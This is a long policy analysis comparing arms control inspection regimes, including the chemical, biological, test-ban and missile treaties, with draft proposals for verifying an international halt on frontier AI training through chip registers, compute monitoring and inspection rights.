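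The chemical talks followed a similar course. The United States retreated from its own inspection proposal in 1991, while it was still trying to secure a treaty, and managed access made a compromise possible. The theory has a weakness, because nobody can directly measure how dangerous a government thinks an inspection would be. Researchers have to infer it from documents, and may be more likely to see a severe risk in talks they know failed.

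### A ban that left inspection for later

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to a law review article by Paris (2002). Britain and the United States gave up verification to get the Soviet Union to join. A party that suspects a violation can only ask the UN Security Council to investigate, which is a weak option, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology.

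The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme during the negotiations, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the violation until 1992, according to the Arms Control Association. UN inspectors also uncovered a large Iraqi programme after the Gulf War. Governments then tried to add a protocol to the BWC. Like the CWC, the draft included mandatory declarations, routine visits to declared sites and short-notice challenge investigations. In return, some developing countries demanded more technology transfers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

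In 1998 the main trade association for American drug companies objected that inspections could expose trade secrets and damage reputations, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

This is how a late request would fail if the timing claim is right. The United States could reject the protocol and keep the ban, whereas rejecting inspections during the chemical talks would have put the whole treaty at risk. An article from the Arms Control Association, written before the decision, argued that the draft already met every demand Washington considered critical, and warned that there might not be another chance.

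But the failure also had other causes. A later article from the Arms Control Association blames John Bolton, the American official in charge of arms control policy, and quotes a former colleague who said Bolton "didn't want any more arms control agreements". An official with that view would probably have opposed a new treaty as firmly as an addition to an old one. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), some countries that had seemed to stall during the talks became keen advocates of verification after the American rejection. Their earlier reluctance suggests that the protocol might have faced difficulties even with American support.

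Biology is also harder to inspect. The BWC bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so inspectors often have to judge intent, while nuclear inspectors have a quantity of material to check. The Additional Protocol and the biological protocol were both late additions that gained support from discoveries in Iraq, but governments adopted only the Additional Protocol, so timing cannot explain the difference. The Additional Protocol had the support of an experienced agency and the American government.

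The BWC has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) but still has no inspection body. After two decades of stalemate, the United States showed more interest in strengthening the treaty at the 2022 review conference, but Russia blocked consensus at a meeting in December 2024, according to Portside. A working group that covers verification met again in August 2026. It then had only five negotiating days left before it was due to report to the 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

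Insisting on inspections in 1972 might have kept the Soviet Union out of the treaty. Other governments might have lost little from its absence, since it cheated anyway. However, the ban did give them a legal standard for condemning its programme.

Negotiators can sometimes postpone a difficult part without giving up leverage. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but put off the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, from the Austrian outlet news.at, reports that nine rounds of talks on those rules had produced no agreement by November 2026. But states cannot sign the pandemic agreement until the rules are finished, so a government that wants the agreement still has a reason to compromise.

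### A test ban that settled inspection first

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996 with its monitoring and inspection rules complete. No state can demand an on-site inspection under those rules until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including China and the United States, still have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

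The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but most of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network already operate. The network's stations have detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Monitoring from outside a country can thus begin before a treaty takes effect, but inspectors gain the right to enter a suspected test site only once the treaty is in force.

Early agreement did not always produce a strong right to inspect. A CTBT inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a 51-member council, whereas a CWC challenge inspection needs none. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated both treaties, only four years apart, and settled both sets of inspection rules before entry into force, so the order of negotiation does not explain why the CTBT, the later treaty, has the higher barrier.

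Demanding inspections could also deter governments from ratifying. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for this effect in a database of 128 agreements. They found no statistically significant relationship between a treaty's number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that had not ratified it. If anything, that share was slightly smaller for treaties with more mechanisms. They suspect that domestic politics matters more.

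That result is reassuring for anyone who wants to settle inspection early, but it covers only concluded agreements and so leaves out talks that failed because of inspections. The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure of how intrusive they are. The more obvious obstacle for the CTBT is the requirement that 44 particular states ratify it. Under the CWC's rule, which required ratification by any 65 states, the CTBT would have entered into force years ago.

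### Missile treaties whose inspections were used

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, settled detailed inspection rules in the INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

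The table compares these treaties with the biological and test bans.

| Treaty | When governments settled inspection | Entry into force | Inspections | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Not settled; protocol talks failed in 2001 | 1975 | No system for them | In force |
| CTBT | In the 1996 text | Not yet | None on site; remote monitoring operates | Awaiting ratifications |
| INF | In the 1987 text | 1988 | Up to 185 short-notice visits by each side over thirteen years, plus the resident teams | Ended in 2019 |
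| START I | In the 1991 text | 1994 | Regular visits until the treaty expired | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | In the 2010 text | 2011 | Up to 18 a year by each side; more than 300 in total by March 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |

The missile treaties are the best examples of inspection rights that negotiators settled first and inspectors then used. But each treaty was between two rivals with similar weapons, who wanted to see inside each other's bases as much as they wanted to protect their own. If one side obstructed a visit, the other could do the same. Each side also had an annual quota of inspections, so a visit, unlike a challenge inspection under the CWC, did not imply an accusation.

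Agreeing on inspection rights early did not protect them under New START once political support had gone. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### What 99 compliance mechanisms can show

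With so few treaties, it is hard to separate the effect of timing from other causes. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database that allows a larger comparison, covering arms control agreements since 1817. About sixty researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days analysing it in April 2026. Part of the database lists 99 verified compliance mechanisms dating from 1959 to 2015. These are provisions that let someone other than the state concerned check what it is doing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count them across 33 treaties, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count the same 99 across 31 agreements.

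The clearest pattern is that international bodies inspect more often when an agreement has more than two parties. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, while in larger agreements an international body inspects under 47 per cent of the mechanisms. These bodies carry out nine of the thirteen challenge verifications in the data, although they account for about a fifth of all mechanisms. They tend to have access to wider areas, whereas states that inspect each other examine particular items more closely. The CWC and INF inspections fit this pattern, whatever the order in which governments negotiated them.

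*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100, combining six features that include the depth of access and whether an inspection starts automatically. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the BWC scored 18.82. The ranking depends on weights the team chose, and the scores measure the inspection rights in the agreements, whether or not anyone used them. The team attributes the high scores mainly to political symmetry between the parties.

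The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth, with 48.82, and does not fit the timing claim well. Iran accepted this monitoring 45 years after the NPT entered into force, because it wanted relief from sanctions. A state can therefore make large concessions after a treaty is in force if other governments offer something new in return. The access did not last, however, and the deal had the limits that Coe and Vaynman would expect. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for an attack.

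When a treaty was negotiated also seems to matter. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) counts 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Governments finished the CWC, the CTBT and the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, and the talks on a biological protocol collapsed just after that decade. The biological talks may have failed because the treaty was already in force, or because the political conditions that had helped the other negotiations were gone.

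None of these analyses has a variable for whether governments agreed on a mechanism before or after the treaty entered into force. Researchers could add one by comparing dates, but the sample would still leave out proposals that failed, such as the biological protocol, so later additions would look more successful than they are. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent cases, because one treaty can contain several and many of the treaties are between Washington and Moscow. With only 31 or 33 agreements and several causes changing together, even a careful statistical test would probably not isolate the effect of timing.

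### How much of the difference timing explains

Timing probably explains a substantial part of the difference in how many states each inspection right binds. The chemical negotiators made access a condition of joining, while the IAEA's Board had to ask for it state by state after the NPT was in force. The American rejection of the biological protocol shows how easily a government can refuse once the treaty exists. But the near-universal acceptance of comprehensive safeguards agreements suggests that the main advantage comes from the obligation to accept inspection, which governments can agree to before they have written all the details.

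The gap of 47 states also exaggerates what an earlier agreement could have achieved. If the NPT had required access like the Additional Protocol's in 1968, some governments would have accepted it, but others might have stayed out of the treaty. The NPT's drafters postponed the details of safeguards partly to avoid that.

When an inspection right was negotiated explains much less about what inspectors can do once they have it. The secrets a host wants to protect better explain the limits on access, and experience with earlier treaties helps explain the protocol's faster procedures. Early agreement also doesn't ensure that governments will use a right. No government has requested a challenge inspection, while IAEA inspectors regularly use complementary access.

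## What inspectors would have to check in an AI halt and what the drafts provide

Chemical inspectors can test a sample for nerve agent and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but inspectors under an AI halt would be looking for an activity, the training of large AI models, on chips that have many other lawful uses. They would have to find out where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether researchers are still working on banned methods for training powerful models with fewer chips.

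The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a full draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt that might last for decades. They call their numbers best guesses, say they are not well versed in international law, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

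### The limits in the draft

During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well on its data. The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers could freely do runs below 10²² FLOP, and states would have to report runs between the two limits before they began. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Developers have released many of these models publicly, so governments could no longer stop people from using them but might still stop large modifications.

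The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed this limit by accident. The table shows how the limits relate, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their maximum speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard an undeclared cluster would be to find |
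|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Increasingly difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult |

The 16-chip limit makes it hard to carry out a banned training run on unmonitored hardware, but it requires governments to find clusters that are much harder to detect than a large data centre.

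### Where the chips are

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days from entry into force to locate its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register to a new Coalition Technical Body. This body would do much of what the IAEA's staff do for nuclear safeguards. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips, and could destroy old chips only under supervision.

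Inspectors could check such a register now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Counting chips is easier than accounting for material at a plutonium plant, because chips are separate objects and inspectors do not have to allow for measurement error. But the interval between updates to the register is long. About 130 H100s could reach the banned level within 90 days, so the cameras would have to reveal a diversion before the next update was due.

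Undeclared chips are the harder problem, as undeclared uranium was in Iraq. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can see the substations and power lines that supply them. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informers and searches to find smaller clusters. Records would miss some smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

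New chips would be easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce those processors. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the NPT.

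Chips might eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop chip security good enough to resist covert tampering by states.

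Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes the worst case, in which distributed training works almost as well as training in one place. If so, 63 groups of 16 chips in different cities could complete a banned run in about twelve days. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so the run would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that 63 small, unregistered groups were connected.

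A register of chip locations could also help an attacker. Scher and colleagues write that concentrating chips makes them easier to strike in a crisis, and their draft allows military action against chips as a last resort. Israel and the United States have bombed sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA, so a government might hesitate to supply an accurate list of its chip locations.

### What the chips are computing

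The draft lets states keep running existing models to answer users' questions (inference). Inspectors at a declared data centre would therefore have to distinguish inference from training, though both often run on the same chips.

One method relies on chips exchanging far more data during training than when serving users. Engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then send text to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not have to read any code, so companies and armed forces could protect more of their secrets.

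Another method, compute accounting, resembles the nuclear material balance. The operator records what each chip did, and inspectors check samples by running the same work again on computers that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too little unexplained time remains for a banned run. At a large site, a small gap in the records would leave enough time for one. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or about 4 per cent of the total. The trusted computers do not exist yet, and building them would require rival governments to agree on every component.

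Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Security features built into chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and separate sensors could measure power use, for comparison with what the operator has declared. The remaining layers are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These need little new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them.

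The six layers are also designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty bans much smaller runs, such as one using 1,000 H100s for twelve days, so even all six layers together might leave part of the ban unverified.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They favour devices outside the chip, which engineers might build and install within months, over new features inside chips, which would take several years to spread. In both schemes, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the data that does not reveal them. The operator later submits the data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. There, the code is used to confirm that the data are the original ones, and an automatic test checks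 them against the rules. In principle, inspectors would learn only whether the operator had complied.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two judgements are compatible because the draft has a crude fallback. If the technical body cannot confirm what chips are doing, the owner must turn them off, and inspectors only have to check that they stay off. This could make a halt verifiable years earlier, but a government could not use some of its most valuable computers until the better methods were ready.

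The draft also relies on the view, dated August 2025, that running existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then. If they can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to examine permitted inference, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training.

### Whether banned research continues

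A limit on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, a developer could match the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete the smaller run in 27 days, compared with two years for the 10²⁴ FLOP run.

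The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which only to monitor. Each state would need a national agency with power to punish violations.

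Inspectors would mostly study people: they could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. A more direct check would be to inspect the code of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These runs would be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had continued banned research.

The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. But tens of millions of people may have basic knowledge of AI. If a few of them worked on a new approach with ordinary computers, they would be very hard to find, and checks on large clusters would miss them.

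Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, but researchers disagree about how far an agreement could rely on them. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could safely depend on them alone. The nuclear record offers some support for each view. Interviews helped inspectors in South Africa after its government had decided to cooperate, but the staff of Iraq's large hidden programme did not expose it in time. The draft tries to encourage disclosure by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, cancelling secrecy clauses in their contracts and offering them asylum.

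These controls would also restrict ordinary freedoms. Researchers could not publish or teach banned work, and officials might monitor their movements. US law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people and would probably face a court challenge.

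### How the draft handles approval and challenge inspections

A state that wanted to do a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and data. Article IV then requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. But the commentary on the same article describes the rule as reporting without approval, so the draft contradicts itself on whether inspectors can block a run.

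Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspection on the CWC's, but parts of it are stricter. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, whereas the CWC allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. Before access is given, officials could inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site.

The draft, however, allows an inspection only if its Executive Council agrees by consensus, whereas under the CWC an inspection goes ahead unless enough other states vote to stop it. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. To check on each other, they would have to rely on the monitoring of declared clusters and on their own intelligence agencies, with which the technical body must share everything it collects.

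The host would also have to approve the inspectors, and no state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The articles do not specify what inspectors may open, copy or test. They also do not mention visas, entry points or flight clearances, for which many CWC parties still lack standing arrangements.

The draft could be changed much faster than either existing treaty. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately alter the FLOP limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty by consensus, without ratification by anyone else. Members outside the Council would be bound by decisions on which they had no vote, and many of them already resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states under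 the NPT.

Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written or to later decisions by the technical body. They compare this with the NPT, which left the content of safeguards to agreements with the IAEA.

| Subject | Settled in the draft | Still to be written or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The three FLOP limits; advance reporting | How to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP |
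| Chip locations | The 16-chip limit; the content and timing of registers | A precise definition of an AI chip; approved ways to destroy chips |
| Chip production | Tracking from manufacture to installation | Which factories, equipment and production steps to monitor, and how |
| Chip use | Continuous checks on site; shutdown if they are inadequate | Which checks to use; how states will help develop better ones |
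| Research | The main restricted subjects | Which work to ban and which to monitor; how to verify compliance |

The missing definition of an AI chip may cause the most trouble. Powerful gaming graphics cards can do much of the same work as AI chips, and a company could design a new chip to fall just outside whatever definition states adopt.

### What the proposals would take from earlier treaties

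*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, and discusses three in detail. The easiest to copy is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government. Krawec also suggests extending voluntary reporting, which AI companies already do when they publish "system cards" on a new model's abilities and risks.

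The third tool, an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre, would be the most useful for a halt, but Krawec considers it the least feasible of the three for now because it needs an authority that can demand it. The database and the voluntary reports are more feasible because nobody has to grant access, but for the same reason, starting with them would give inspectors no right to enter a building.

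Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala group, propose a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so that no one would have to make an accusation, even if the suspect had a powerful ally. They would model the new organisation on the OPCW and the network on the test ban treaty's monitoring stations.

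An automatic trigger might have helped in Syria and Sudan, but it is harder to design for computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that classifying a chip's work from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. A trigger set too low would send inspectors to many data centres that were following the rules, while one set too high would let an operator learn to cheat without setting it off. The Uppsala group leaves the trigger settings to future work.

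| Proposal | From nuclear practice | From chemical practice | Mainly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Declared sites, continuous cameras, interviews with staff | Challenge inspections; short deadlines for answering an accusation | Powers reserved for the United States and China |
| Harack and colleagues | Inspection of equipment followed by constant monitoring | No specific right | A neutral data centre that tests secret data |
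| Baker and colleagues | Separate checks for declared and undeclared activity | No specific right | Taps and sensors attached to chips |
| Krawec | Public-source database, voluntary reports, inventories | No specific right | Little |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Continuous remote monitoring | Challenge inspections, without the need for an accuser | Automatic triggers |

The nuclear column's entries for the Oxford report and the six layers show only a resemblance, since neither scheme copies a particular treaty right. More of the table comes from nuclear practice than from chemical practice, probably because computing, like the handling of nuclear material, goes on all the time at known sites. The main contribution from chemical practice is access to undeclared sites.

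Scher and colleagues also include a promise, borrowed from missile treaties, not to interfere with other states' satellites and similar means of surveillance. All ten such promises in the Uppsala database are in bilateral treaties, although Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in the test ban treaty.

### Where the comparison with older treaties fails

Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. This slightly overstates the difference, because the CWC also covers chemicals such as phosgene that industry uses in bulk. Still, a factory needs time and equipment to switch from plastics to weapons, whereas an operator can switch a chip to another task by loading different software. The draft treaty counts the operations used to train a model rather than judging whether the model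 is dangerous. This gives inspectors a clear test, but it bans some harmless models and permits any dangerous model that a developer can train with fewer operations than the limit.

Computing also leaves few physical traces, unlike the enrichment work at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop. An operator with 24 hours' warning could erase a model and its records, or copy the model to a small drive and hide it, and the chips would look the same as before. A challenge inspection could still find an undeclared cluster, because racks of chips and cooling equipment are hard to remove in a day, but it would be much less likely to show what the cluster had been doing. Many of the proposals therefore depend on continuous monitoring, or on devices that create a reliable record as the work happens.

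AI technology changes faster than treaty rules usually do. AI capabilities advance in cycles of six to 24 months, according to the Uppsala group, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely apply. The parties to the CWC took almost twenty months to add the Novichok agents to their lists. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given model would fall about sixfold over the same period, and a computing limit that was safe at the start would become far too high.

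Recruitment would be difficult as well. An AI inspectorate would need people with skills similar to those of senior engineers at frontier AI companies, who may earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000. Companies would also keep trying to hire AI inspectors away.

### What governments and laboratories have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a series of talks it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. None of the reported terms lets either country inspect the other's data centres.

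Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in steps, and the dialogue resembles an early one. The two governments would open secure channels, then exchange confidential information about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would wait until after these steps to test ways to verify how chips are used and to negotiate binding limits.

AI companies have offered outsiders closer access. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary in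 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The evaluators are the nearest existing equivalent to the auditors in the draft treaty, since both would observe research from inside a company. But the draft's auditors would come from the United States and China and would have access under a treaty. The evaluators depend on voluntary promises, which a company can withdraw and which so far do not entitle a foreign government to see what the evaluators find.

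## Which inspection rights to settle before an AI halt and which to leave for later

Governments could build step by step from voluntary promises like these to a full halt. They could instead write every inspection rule before the treaty binds anyone. Or they could settle at the start where inspectors may go and who may send them, and let a permanent body revise the technical rules later.

### Three views of the right order

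The chemical weapons negotiators came closest to writing a full annex first. None of the AI proposals described above goes that far, but the main argument for a full annex applies strongly to AI. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that limits its own AI development may fall behind, so it may refuse to stop unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too. Before it signs, such a state will want to know whether inspectors can enter a rival's military data centre. A complete annex would settle that question and hold every party to the same terms.

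Belfield (2024) argues for building up oversight gradually in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would first notify their own governments of large training runs, then submit usage reports and accept audits of their data centres. An international agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and would eventually hold trial inspections. A separate agreement would create a registry of advanced chips, and only countries with certified regulation could import the chips. Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next, because governments that follow the rules will want to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding. He notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. But he designed this system to regulate frontier training, and such a system can be built more slowly than one for a halt.

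Gradual steps also let governments ban only what they can check. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They also propose stages, but only as a route to their full agreement.

Their draft treaty comes closest to the remaining option, fixed access rights with adjustable technical rules. It gives inspectors continuous access to declared data centres, and the technical body chooses and updates their methods. The reasoning is that governments already know which buildings inspectors would need to enter, but not which devices will work in five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to the end of a halt. He surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions for ending it entirely. He recommends a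 fixed period of restraint, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for safely resuming development.

The two records best support combining fixed rights with adjustable rules. Even the CWC, the obvious model for a full annex, mixed the two. Its drafters made the challenge inspection rules hard to change but let the parties update the technical lists. The Additional Protocol makes a similar division.

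A purely gradual approach has worked less well when it depends on states volunteering for more access, as the slow spread of the Additional Protocol shows. AI chips might make this approach work better, because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years and most countries have to import them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each item of nuclear dual-use equipment. Suppliers could therefore keep asking importing countries for more access after a halt began. They would have much less leverage over the United States or China, the two countries a halt most needs to bind.

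### What to settle for each obligation

The table divides each obligation into what negotiators should fix in the treaty and what they can leave to a technical body. The last column is a judgement of how well the chemical and nuclear records support the division.

| Obligation | Fix before the halt begins | Leave for later | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | The duty to register, the contents of an entry, the right to count chips | Borderline cases in the definition of an AI chip | High |
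| Access to undeclared sites | A right to enter any site, military ones included | Detailed guidance on protecting secrets | High |
| Who may trigger a visit | Both the parties and the technical body, with a vote needed only to stop a visit | Settings for any automatic trigger | Moderate |
| Refusal | No right to refuse, and a penalty that needs no further vote | Very little | Moderate |
| Logs and code | The duty to keep records and let inspectors test them | File formats, tests and software | Low |
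| Monitoring equipment | The right to install and replace approved devices | The list of devices | High |
| Thresholds | Starting values and the procedure for changing them | Later values | High |

Both older regimes required an initial declaration, and delays did damage, as when the United States declared its chemical industry three years late.

The deadlines in the draft AI treaty need revising, however. Its articles give states 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to an appendix, finding clusters of 16 to 100 may take up to two years. The appendix's timetable is more realistic. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Each deadline roughly matches the time a cluster of that size would need to complete a banned run. Scher and colleagues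 concede that staged deadlines would give states more chances to hide chips.

The historical case for early agreement is strongest for access to undeclared sites. Iraq exploited the lack of such access, and many governments have still not accepted it under the Additional Protocol. If this right were left for later and the United States or China refused it, inspectors would lack it in the countries where it mattered most.

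Negotiators would also have to settle how to treat military and intelligence data centres. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but does not specify who decides which sites are sensitive. If each government decided, it could hide a project in a building it had classified as sensitive, so the technical body or a panel from both sides would have to decide instead.

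Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access into an AI halt treaty would be a mistake. Those rules let a host log off its computers and cover electronic equipment to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. That does little to hinder inspectors looking for nerve agent, but in a data centre it would hide the evidence they came for. A halt treaty would need its own rule, under which a host could hide the content of a model or its data but not the number of chips, how they are connected or how much computing they have done.

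The CWC's challenge inspection has never been used, which is a good reason to let the technical body start visits itself, as IAEA staff can under the Additional Protocol. The parties should also keep a right to demand a visit, since their intelligence agencies may know of sites the body has missed. The draft lets either the United States or China veto an inspection, whereas under the CWC's principle it would go ahead unless both objected. Confidence here can only be moderate, because IAEA staff have mostly used their power in cooperative countries and never against a rival comparable in strength to the United States.

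The treaty can specify how a refusal to admit inspectors will be treated, although no wording can force a state to let them in, as North Korea and Iran have shown. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could presume that a state that will not cooperate has broken the rules, or that the treaty could make non-cooperation a violation in itself. The draft already requires owners to switch off declared chips that inspectors cannot verify. Negotiators could extend this to undeclared sites, for example by stopping chip deliveries to a state that refuses entry. The penalty should be automatic, because the Security Council took no effective action when the IAEA reported North Korea in 1993. A government already under suspicion would not agree to such a rule, so the rule has to be in the original text. It is much less certain that the penalty would restrain a country that makes its own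 chips.

Logs and code are the nearest equivalent to chemical samples. Governments repeatedly narrowed the right to take samples, in two cases by barring them from leaving the country. The draft similarly bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility, so they could not ask a second laboratory to check a disputed result. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could do this checking, provided the treaty required operators to send disputed records there. The treaty should also set how long operators keep records and let inspectors choose which pieces of work to rerun. Confidence is low because no treaty has tried this and the methods are still immature.

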